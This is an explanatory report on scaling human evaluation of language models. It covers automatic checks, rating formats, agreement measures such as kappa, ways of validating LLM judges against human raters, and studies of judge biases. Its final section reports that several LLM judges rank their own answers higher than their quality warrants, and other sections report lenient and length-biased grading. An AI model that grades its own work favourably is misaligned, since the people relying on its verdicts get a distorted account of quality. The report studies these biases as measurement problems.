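# Scaling human evaluation of large language models when AI graders are unreliable

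## What it takes to evaluate a language model's outputs

A large language model turns a prompt into an output, which may be an answer, an essay, a computer program or a long series of actions in software. Evaluating the model means collecting a sample of outputs, getting a verdict on each one, and combining the verdicts into a claim about the model, for instance that it drafts contracts better than last year's version. The hard part is getting the verdicts, which can come from a program that checks the output, a person who reads it (a human rater), or another language model prompted or trained to grade it (an LLM judge).

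### Programs, people and models as sources of a verdict

When a program can check a model's outputs, using one is usually the best choice. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable when a definitive ground truth determines whether the output is correct. For example, a program can compare the final number in a maths problem with the known answer, or run code against its tests. These checks cost very little, and nobody has to inspect each output.

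Formal proof is the clearest case of output that software can check. Lean, a proof assistant dating from 2013, verifies every step of a proof written in its own formal language. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how this spares mathematicians much of their repeated manual checking. Once Lean accepts a proof, neither a human rater nor an LLM judge has to grade it. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, because Lean also accepts a valid proof of the wrong theorem, a problem highlighted in the university course notes *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*.

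Programs can also check some work that looks much messier. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,000 tasks for AI agents in 33 desktop applications. For each application, a program checks the agent's work by reading the application's internal state, such as saved files, settings and browser history. These programs agreed with human verdicts more closely than an LLM judge did, especially when success depended on fine details of that state. An LLM judge that works from screenshots can credit a result that looks right even though the underlying file is wrong. Each application needs custom code, however, with about 18 inspection commands.

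But a program only checks what its author thought to encode. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and automated tests decide whether each fix counts. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares those tests with the judgment of the software's maintainers (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change). METR, which evaluates AI agents, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. Some changes broke other code or failed to fix the bug, and others worked but fell short on code quality. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the share may well be different now. Tests can also be too strict.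 OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench were so specific that they could reject correct fixes.

Essays, advice and research reports often have no single correct answer that a program could check for. Several outcomes can be valid, and Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that which one is better may depend on context, on preferences, or on consequences that only appear later. The same is true of many long agent runs. A program can confirm that a spreadsheet exists and that its columns add up, but it can't easily check whether the analysis was worth doing. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a reference text, which is little help when a good answer could use different words.

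*VeriGraph* (2026), a project on data-analysis agents, evaluates tasks both with and without known answers. When a task has a known answer, an LLM judge compares the agent's submission with it for accuracy, completeness and invented content. When there is no known answer, only a person or a model can judge the submission. For these tasks, the LLM judge scores relevance, depth and logical soundness, using a summary of the evidence the agent saw.

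### Rating formats and reference labels

In the simplest format, the rater scores a single output with a number, perhaps from 1 to 10, or a category such as "safe" or "unsafe". In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and says which is better, sometimes with a tie allowed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between these formats. Single scores may miss subtle differences between outputs, and they are likely to drift if the judge model changes. Comparisons are less prone to these problems, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs, and twenty make 190.

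In a ranking task, the rater puts several outputs in order at once. Ranking five outputs yields ten pairwise preferences, but the rater has to keep all five in mind.

A rubric breaks the verdict up into a written list of criteria, often weighted. In the version that *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes, an LLM judge decides whether an output meets each criterion, and the score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total of the positive weights:

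$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $z_k$ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if it doesn't. For example, an invented rubric for advice about a child's fever has three criteria: the answer lists the danger signs (weight 5), gives the right dose of medicine (weight 3), and recommends antibiotics without reason (weight −4). An answer that lists the danger signs, omits the dose and recommends antibiotics without reason scores (5 − 4) / 8, or 0.125. An answer that meets the first two criteria but not the third scores 1.

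An evaluator tests a rater or an LLM judge by comparing each verdict with a reference label, which is the verdict taken as correct. The label comes from an answer key if one exists, and otherwise usually from experts or the majority of several raters. On open-ended work, the reference label is therefore also a judgement, and it can be unreliable. METR also showed its maintainers human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. This is a sensible correction for an average, but it doesn't identify which individual verdicts were wrong.

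### Agreement, reliability and validity

Reliability is whether repeated ratings agree with each other. The obvious measure is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict, but this flatters them whenever one verdict is much commoner than the other. Two raters who said "A" nearly every time would agree nearly every time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

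The observed agreement is $p_o$. The chance agreement, $p_e$, is how often the raters would agree if each gave verdicts at random but at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two raters each compare the same 100 pairs of answers. Each chooses A for 80 pairs and B for 20, and they agree on 86 (73 times on A and 13 on B). By chance, both would choose A for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the pairs and both would choose B for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.56. If each rater had split their choices evenly between A and B, the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72.

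The gap between raw agreement and kappa is just as wide in real data. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed how researchers report their human evaluations and measured the agreement of their own coders. On yes-or-no questions, the coders agreed with the lead authors' consensus 81% of the time, but kappa was only 0.51. On multiple-choice questions, they agreed only 69% of the time, yet kappa was 0.52, presumably because chance agreement is less likely when there are more options. No single kappa threshold suits every task, because kappa depends on the number of categories and how evenly raters use them. Krippendorff's alpha is the equivalent for several raters, and it can be calculated even when some ratings are missing.

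Ratings are valid if they measure what the evaluator wants to measure. *LLJ Cards* (2026), which borrows from measurement theory in the social sciences, treats an LLM judge's scores as valid if one can meaningfully interpret them in terms of a concept defined beforehand. A judge that is told to score helpfulness but always picks the longer answer would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because its scores would measure length.

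*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests LLM judges by editing the texts they evaluate. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit changes only style, and change it when a small edit alters the quality being judged. Human annotators decided which way each edit should move the verdict. Seven LLM judges, tested across four domains and set to a comparable level of steadiness, scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts under edits that should not matter and 0.319 for responding to edits that should. They tended to detect edits that made a claim cover more cases, but largely missed edits that made a claim more strongly worded.

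Agreement with human raters doesn't establish that an LLM judge is valid either. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues warn in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) that human raters and LLM judges may look aligned simply because similar biases affect both. High agreement is valuable, but its value depends on how good the human verdicts were.

### How the LLM judge came into use

LLM judges owe much of their standing to a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, the first systematic study of an idea others had already tried. At the time, users strongly preferred the new chat assistants to the raw models underneath them, but the two scored similarly on the standard benchmarks, which were mostly short questions with fixed answers. The obvious alternative, asking people, was slow and expensive.

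MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories that range from writing and roleplay to maths and coding. Six models answered the questions. Then 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes, and GPT-4 judged the same answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

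I would be wrong to call this a weak result, but it is narrower than its reputation.

The percentages are raw agreement, and chance alone gives 50% on a two-way vote. If the votes split evenly, the two figures correspond to kappas of about 0.70 and 0.62. With ties counted, agreement on the first-turn answers dropped to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people. Agreement also depended heavily on which models were compared, from about 70% when the two were close to nearly 100% when one was far better. The test included some very easy comparisons because the six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. Someone choosing between two good models today faces mostly hard comparisons, though current judges are also far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023.

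The method still spread quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. LLM judges appeared in under 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the LLM judge against human ratings. Zheng and colleagues had done that check for one set of questions and one generation of models, and much of the field seems to have treated it as sufficient.

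### Four things that "scaling" can mean

Scaling human evaluation can mean judging more outputs, judging harder outputs, covering more fields and languages, or getting results sooner. A method that helps with one of these may not help with another.

Volume is the most familiar problem. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, but comparing every pair of six models on them takes 1,200 comparisons of whole conversations, even if each is rated only once. A seventh model would add 480 more. Mei and colleagues hit the same limit in their own review. They sampled 356 papers to code by hand, completed 284, and used a language model to label the rest of a collection of more than 1,800. If volume is the only problem, the human verdicts are sound but too few. An evaluator can then use a small random sample of human ratings to correct a large number of model scores, or can send people only the outputs on which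 their verdict matters most.

As outputs get longer and require more expertise, human raters take more time over each verdict and become less certain of it. The professionals who graded OpenAI's GDPval benchmark took about an hour per comparison. Extra raters add little if they all overlook the same flaw in an argument. Yang, Fu and colleagues note that when outputs are near or beyond expert level, raters may need a model's help to find the errors at all. Evaluators therefore have to improve each individual verdict, by using better-qualified raters, allowing more time, or giving raters AI-made evidence and critiques to work from. Using an LLM judge instead is risky on such work. On the graded tasks that Bavaresco and colleagues collected, every model they tested tracked non-experts' ratings more closely than experts' ratings. Those models are old now, but a judge's agreement with crowdworkers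 still doesn't show that it would catch the errors a specialist would.

Evaluating a model across many fields is also difficult because a judge that works in one field may fail in another. In the same collection of 20 datasets, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.84 on one set of instruction-following examples and 0.01 on medical safety. The medical score was low partly because models often gave explanations instead of verdicts, and the researchers filled in the missing verdicts with random labels. Apart from translation tasks, nearly all of the data was in English, so the study provides little evidence about other languages. Broad evaluation requires raters who know each field and language, a way to write down their standards so that others can apply them, and a new check of the judge for each field or language.

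A team in the middle of training a model wants scores within hours, but human evaluation has delays that money doesn't easily remove. Mei and colleagues trained their coders for three weeks before the real work began. A standing pool of trained raters shortens the wait. An LLM judge can also shorten it by giving provisional scores immediately, with people auditing a sample afterwards. But the team will act on those scores until the audit is finished, so if the judge is bad, a slow audit leaves the team relying on bad scores for longer.

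## Checking an LLM judge against human ratings

Comparing an LLM judge's verdicts with human ones sounds simple, but several common ways of doing it flatter the judge.

### The steps of a validation

The sample should come from the task the judge will do, because a judge can be good at one part of a task and bad at another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compared several models with people who had assessed photographs of skin lesions. The models could replace a human rater on questions about colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

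The sample also needs enough bad outputs. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges, which includes a warning that a lenient judge can look accurate when most of the test items are fine. If 95 of 100 answers are acceptable, a judge that passes everything agrees with the raters 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0. An evaluator who expects few failures can add known bad outputs and report separately how many the judge catches.

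Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items and at least three raters. That is usually enough to decide whether a judge is acceptable, but not to measure its agreement with human ratings precisely. With 100 items, an observed agreement of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. An evaluator who adjusts the judge's prompt also needs fresh items for the final check. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026) used 100 submissions to improve the prompt and rubric for a judge of students' creative work, and another 180 to test the result.

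The raters should work independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The evaluator should keep each rater's ratings as well as the majority verdict, because the later steps use them.

Kappa is a sensible measure of agreement when the verdicts are categories. For numerical scores, evaluators often report a correlation, which measures whether the judge and the raters put the outputs in a similar order. A judge that scores every output five points higher than the raters do still correlates perfectly with them, so evaluators should also report the average difference between the judge's scores and the human ones.

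In a pairwise comparison, the judge should see every pair in both orders. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of video editing, every model used as a judge showed a consistent position bias, tending to favour the first video. Averaging over both orders corrects the overall win rate. If the verdict on a particular pair changes with the order, though, averaging doesn't show which output is better, and evaluators usually count that pair as a tie.

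The evaluator should also run the judge several times on the same items. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. They recommend at least three runs at temperature 0, with caching switched off so that the software can't return a stored answer.

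Finally, the evaluator compares how often the judge agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. Many studies get this wrong by comparing the judge with a pooled label, such as the majority verdict, but comparing the raters with each other one pair at a time. Pooling cancels out some of the raters' individual mistakes, which makes the pooled label easier for the judge to match. Suppose three raters and a judge each give the right verdict on 80% of yes-or-no items, and their mistakes are independent. Any two raters will agree on 68% of the items, but the judge will agree with the majority on about 74%, so it will look better than the raters even though it is equally accurate.

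The validation in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compares the average correlation between pairs of human raters to the judge's correlation with the consensus of all three, so it measures people and the judge against different standards. A fairer comparison leaves out one rater at a time and measures both that rater and the judge against the remaining raters. The choice of comparison can reverse the result. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), the usual comparison often made judges appear to match or surpass people on three benchmarks. With a matched human baseline and other controls, people outperformed the judges on all three.

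### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turned this leave-one-out comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no answer. The question is whether an evaluator can justify using the judge instead of recruiting another human rater. The test has five steps:

1. Leave out one rater and treat the others' ratings as the target.
2. For each item, measure how closely the judge matches the remaining raters, and how closely the left-out rater does. For categories, this is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same verdict. For numerical scores, it is the distance from their scores.
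3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the person, $\rho^f$, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge, $\rho^h$. Items on which they did equally well count towards both.
4. Test whether $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the money and effort that the judge saves.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests at once. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

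The test statistic in the fourth step is

$$t = \frac{(\rho^h - \rho^f) - \varepsilon}{s / \sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $s$ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. A strongly negative value favours the judge.

The result depends heavily on the allowance. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the judge would replace experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Suppose that, out of 100 items, the judge matches the other raters better than the left-out person on 8, the person does better on 16, and they tie on 76. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.84 and $\rho^h$ is 0.92, so the person is the better rater. With an allowance of 0.2, $t$ is about −2.5 and the judge still wins. With an allowance of 0.1, $t$ is only −0.4 and the judge does not win. A pass therefore means that the judge is not too much worse than a person, given what it saves. Anyone reporting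 a pass should also state the allowance.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed the test with some form of prompting. With plain instructions, no model passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries. With four worked examples in the prompt, two models passed on SummEval, but none passed on MT-Bench.

The MT-Bench failure seems odd because Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people on that benchmark about as well as people agreed with each other. The human data may partly explain it. Each item in this version had only about two raters, so leaving one out usually left a single person to compare against. Even a good judge will struggle to pass when raters are few or disagree a lot, so a failure is a reason to check the instructions and the raters as well as the judge.

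The test also needs raters who have worked on the same items, which large rating projects often don't have. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the test to work without them. The procedure repeatedly resamples the items, draws a few human ratings for each, and replaces one of them with the judge's. The judge passes if agreement within the mixed panels is about as high as within the all-human panels. The procedure often needed only about 100 items, and models passed in about half of the real-world setups.

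Both versions treat the raters' shared opinion as correct. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the ratings are categories, a judge that always gives the majority verdict does best on their measure. If the majority is wrong, that judge is also wrong but still gets a perfect score.

### What the prompt, the scale and the model change

An LLM judge consists of a model and its instructions, and changing either can change the verdicts. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models, including some newer than those in Norman and colleagues' study, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The judges rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity, using three prompts and four rating scales. The average design had an overall bias of only 0.11 points on a seven-point scale.

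Changing only the scale shifted a judge's average toxicity rating by as much as 0.93 points. The −3 to 3 scale did worst, probably because models treated its midpoint as "neutral" rather than moderately toxic. Longer prompts with examples reduced the problem. Finer scales, such as 0 to 100, did slightly better than 1 to 7, whereas *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the best agreement with people on a scale of 0 to 5. The two studies compared different scales on different material, so there is little reason to treat either result as a general rule.

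Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the judges decide whether 600 answers to very hard questions were correct, given the right answer to each. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average, though this figure is somewhat generous because most of the reference labels came from the judges' own consensus. Longer prompts barely changed the accuracy but made the judges stricter. Wrong answers that the judges accepted made up 81% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. Accuracy alone doesn't show this change, which matters a great deal when accepting a bad answer does more harm than rejecting a good one.

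The choice of judge model mattered more than the prompt or the amount of reasoning, and no model was best under every design. Averaging the ratings of three judges built on different models cut the average deviation from human ratings by more than a third. According to Lagonsin, Google's guidance recommends using at least two models and a separate judge for each criterion. Using several judges helps less when they make the same mistakes.

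Updating the judge model can also invalidate an earlier check against human ratings. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used 12 judges to score 2,377 student essays and compared five pairs of model versions. Every version change made the scoring harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A validation result applies only to the model, version and prompt tested, so evaluators need to repeat at least part of the check after changing any of them.

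### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran the broadest of these checks in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgements from 21 models made by nine providers. They used three benchmarks: 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench with human votes on which answer was better, 350 pairs from JudgeBench labelled by objective correctness rather than taste, and 2,981 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from RewardBench.

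On MT-Bench, the best judges agreed with people about 85% of the time, yet their kappas were only around 0.5. Chance agreement, to which Norman and colleagues attribute the gap, explains only part of it. With three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie) and a chance agreement of one in three, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap seems to come from pairs that people called a tie, which the 85% figure excludes but the kappas apparently include.

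Zheng and colleagues' older results fit this explanation. With ties counted, the agreement they measured on first-turn answers corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.49 between GPT-4 and people, and about 0.45 among people. If the same is true of the newer judges, they are good at picking the better answer when people see a clear difference, but much worse at recognising when people see none. They may also be close to the limit that human disagreement sets on MT-Bench, which would explain why all 21 kappas fall in a narrow range, between 0.38 and 0.51.

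JudgeBench separates the judges much more clearly than MT-Bench, with kappas from 0.27 to 0.88. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both reached about 96% raw agreement. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, kappa barely changes on MT-Bench (0.45, 0.45 and 0.46) but rises substantially on JudgeBench (0.31, 0.49 and 0.61). Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, although the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14.

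The table shows six of the judges. Repeatability is the agreement between repeated runs on MT-Bench, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changed when the two answers swapped places.

| Judge | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | Repeatability | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 4% | 2% |
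| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 8% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 11% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 12% | 22% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 19% | 37% |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the two most repeatable judges, but they also had the strongest position bias. A judge can be both, since one that always picked the first answer would repeat itself perfectly. Norman and colleagues measure position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that go to the first answer, which gives 0.19 for Qwen and 0.13 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The flip rates are easier to interpret, because tied verdicts may affect the bias score. A judge that flipped on 19% of pairs and never called a tie could have a bias score of at most about 0.10.

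Answer order can also distort agreement scores on a benchmark. The standard way of loading RewardBench always puts the preferred answer first, so every reference label is "A". Kappa is then 0 however good the judge is. Norman and colleagues therefore randomised the order.

Length bias had almost vanished, with a correlation below 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length across all 21 judges. This is slightly surprising, since fuller answers are often better. The results come from a single prompt for pairwise comparison. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited built-in reasoning in the models that have it, and those judges might do better, or at least differently, without these restrictions.

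### Agreement with whom?

An LLM judge's measured agreement with human raters depends on the raters as much as on the judge. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how large this effect can be, using SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries written by 16 systems about 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had the open model Qwen2.5 32B judge the same summaries, then compared its scores with those of each panel separately.

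Averaged over the four qualities, the judge's correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers.

The crowdworkers did not rate at random, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the judge's near-zero correlation with them. Each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, and both the crowdworker and expert panels were reliable by the usual measures. A weak judge does not explain it either, because the experts' average score predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did. Increasing the judge's size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed near zero.

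The expert and crowdworker panels seem to have measured different things. The experts' scores depended partly on which system had written the summary, while the crowdworkers' scores depended partly on which article was being summarized and hardly at all on the system. The crowdworkers' ratings are therefore close to useless for comparing the quality of the systems' summaries, however consistent they are. Before testing any judge, an evaluator can check whether the human ratings distinguish between the systems being compared.

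This result comes from one dataset, with judges from one model family. The panels also worked differently, because the experts had a second round in which they could see each other's earlier scores, which probably increased their agreement. The result does not show that judges generally agree more with experts, and Bavaresco and colleagues found the opposite on their graded tasks. A claim that a judge "agrees with humans" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which humans.

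### Where judges match people and where they don't

LLM judges can agree closely with a human expert when the rubric leaves little room for opinion. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that respond to computer break-ins, splits each case into specific checkpoints. On a sample of 60 checkpoints, the judges' scores matched a security expert's with a weighted kappa of 0.94, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The comparison used only one expert, so it doesn't show how closely two experts would have agreed.

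Globerson and colleagues tested an LLM judge on a much less clear-cut question, how skilled people are at resolving conflicts and managing projects. They recorded 373 conversations in which people worked on a task with AI teammates, and had two education specialists rate those skills. Even after several rounds of training, the specialists' agreement was moderate, with kappas between 0.45 and 0.64. The judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

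That result required a statistical model as well as a good prompt. The judge, a Gemini model, rated every turn of a conversation 20 times. The statistical model, which had learned from the specialists' own ratings, then converted the judge's ratings into an overall score. This fitted the judge to these particular experts, although the evaluators always tested it on conversations left out of the fitting. The texts were also human contributions to a conversation, so the result may not apply to grading a model's outputs.

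An LLM judge graded more generously than human raters in a field experiment at the retailer Gap. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, asked employees to write business documents with an AI assistant and used GPT-4o-mini to grade them. Pairs of trained raters also graded a sample, and both raters finished grading 61 documents. The judge's scores were on average 4.9 points higher than the raters', on scales with a maximum of 20 or 22. On one of the two tasks, the judge gave full marks to 68% of all the documents, so it could hardly distinguish between them.

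It is less certain whether the judge at least ranked the documents as people did. Farach and colleagues report rank correlations with the human scores of 0.79 on one task and 0.58 on the other, which is fairly good. They also report negative weighted kappas, which would mean that the judge agreed with people less than expected by chance. Generous scoring can pull a weighted kappa towards zero, but it can't explain values as low as −0.40 alongside correlations this high. At least one set of figures is probably wrong, and the paper's other agreement measures fit the correlations better.

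Length was a clearer problem. On the first task, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with word count. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, the same model that had a length bias of about 0.01 in Norman and colleagues' pairwise test. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because some of the longer documents may really have been better. But a model with almost no length bias when comparing pairs of chatbot answers may still be biased when scoring whole documents one at a time. Length also affected the experiment's main finding. Employees who followed a structured way of working with the AI scored about 5 points lower than the others, and a third of that difference disappeared after adjusting for length.

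Farach and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against the larger GPT-4o and found a correlation of 0.92 between the two models' scores. This check didn't reveal the generous scoring, because the two models were generous to nearly the same degree. Comparison with human ratings did reveal it, but showed little else about the judge, because the human raters barely agreed with each other (weighted kappa of 0.21). Even an excellent judge would have looked poor when compared with such inconsistent ratings. To learn much more about the judge, the evaluators would have needed a clearer rubric or better-trained raters.

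## Where LLM judges go wrong

An agreement score averages over many verdicts, so it can be high even when a judge consistently errs in the same direction. Judges may overrate their own answers, and they often miss errors in work that is hard for them. Different judges also tend to make the same mistakes.

### Judges and their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs, or those of its model family, higher than their quality warrants. A judge may also rank its own answers first because they are the best, so researchers have to control for quality to detect self-preference. They do this in different ways and get different results.

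Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, kept the answer the same and changed the judge. They took 620 questions that US physicians had submitted to the platform OpenEvidence, and had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer each one. The same eight models then ranked all the answers from first to eighth, in random order and with the authors' names hidden. The rank bias of model $j$ on question $q$ is

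$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

where $r_{kqj}$ is the place that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer. The sum covers the seven other judges, so $D_{jq}$ is positive when a model places its own answer nearer the top than the others do.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The table also shows the score bias (the same comparison using rubric scores out of 5) and the win rate (how often a judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's). The two columns of average places are derived from the published rank biases and win rates.

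| Judge | Place from other judges | Place from itself | Rank bias | Score bias | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
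| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The measures disagree because the score gap also depends on how harshly a judge marks, and the win rate also depends on how good the judge's own answers are. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of the competition. A judge that marks everything harshly would produce this pattern, because harshness lowers scores without changing ranks. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99% of competitors, but the other judges also ranked them best overall, so it deserved most of those wins. Qwen 3.8 27B rarely preferred its own answers, so it would look impartial on win rate alone. But its answers were the weakest of the eight, and it still ranked them slightly too high.

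Rank bias is also a flawed measure, because a model that other judges already rank near the top can't place itself much higher. The other judges placed Opus at 2.0 on average, so the largest bias it could have shown was about 1.0, and it showed 0.97. A model in the middle of the field, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, can move itself up much further. The table is therefore a poor guide to which of the strong judges is most biased.

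On average, the models ranked their own answers about one place too high. The true ranks of eight answers must average 4.5, whatever their quality, but the ranks the models gave themselves averaged 3.4. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when the study came out, so in any single case a model may have been right about its own answer and the others wrong.

Removing the rubric barely changed the bias, which was 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. In simulated patient consultations, the bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. The judges also ranked longer answers higher, by 1.31 places for each doubling in length, although the longer answers may have been more complete.

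Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for answers of equal quality instead. Twenty models answered 100 everyday prompts, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, seeing every pair in both orders. Its self-preference is

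$$\beta = \rho - \rho_{\text{null}}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times. The baseline $\rho_{\text{null}}$ comes from pairs in which neither answer was its own. One answer in each pair is the designated target, and $\rho_{\text{null}}$ is how often the model chose that target both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat, for example, chose its own answer both times in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, so its $\beta$ is 0.31.

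Only eight of the twenty models significantly favoured their own answers. Nine were biased against their own answers, most strongly Claude Sonnet 4.5 ($\beta$ = −0.23), and three were close to neutral.

Strength didn't predict fairness either. Yang and colleagues also tested whether each model could pick the better of two answers that clearly differed in quality. Thirteen did so at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured their own answers by a clear margin, four marked their own answers down and three were close to neutral. LongCat, the most biased, was also the most accurate at 87%. But all thirteen scored between 81% and 87% on just 100 pairs each, which is too narrow a range to rank them by strength. The result does show that competent judges can be biased either for or against their own answers.

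The negative scores need careful reading because the baseline can't remove a judge's general taste in style, which Yang and colleagues meant it to do. It uses each pair of third-party answers in both roles, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge was consistent, whatever style the judge likes. A judge that prefers answers longer than its own will get a negative score for that reason alone. The quality scores are also rough, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on a typical answer, about twice the gap within which two answers counted as equal. But human experts agreed with the automatic method on 80% of deliberately difficult pairs, which is fairly reassuring.

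The medical result and this one can both be true. Suppose a model writes short answers and every judge, including the model itself, prefers long ones. The model will tend to choose a longer answer over its own, which Yang and colleagues would record as marking itself down. If other judges penalise its short answers even more heavily, Ansari and colleagues would record the same behaviour as self-preference. The medical result matters more for ranking several models, because it shows how the ranking changes when one of the competitors is the judge.

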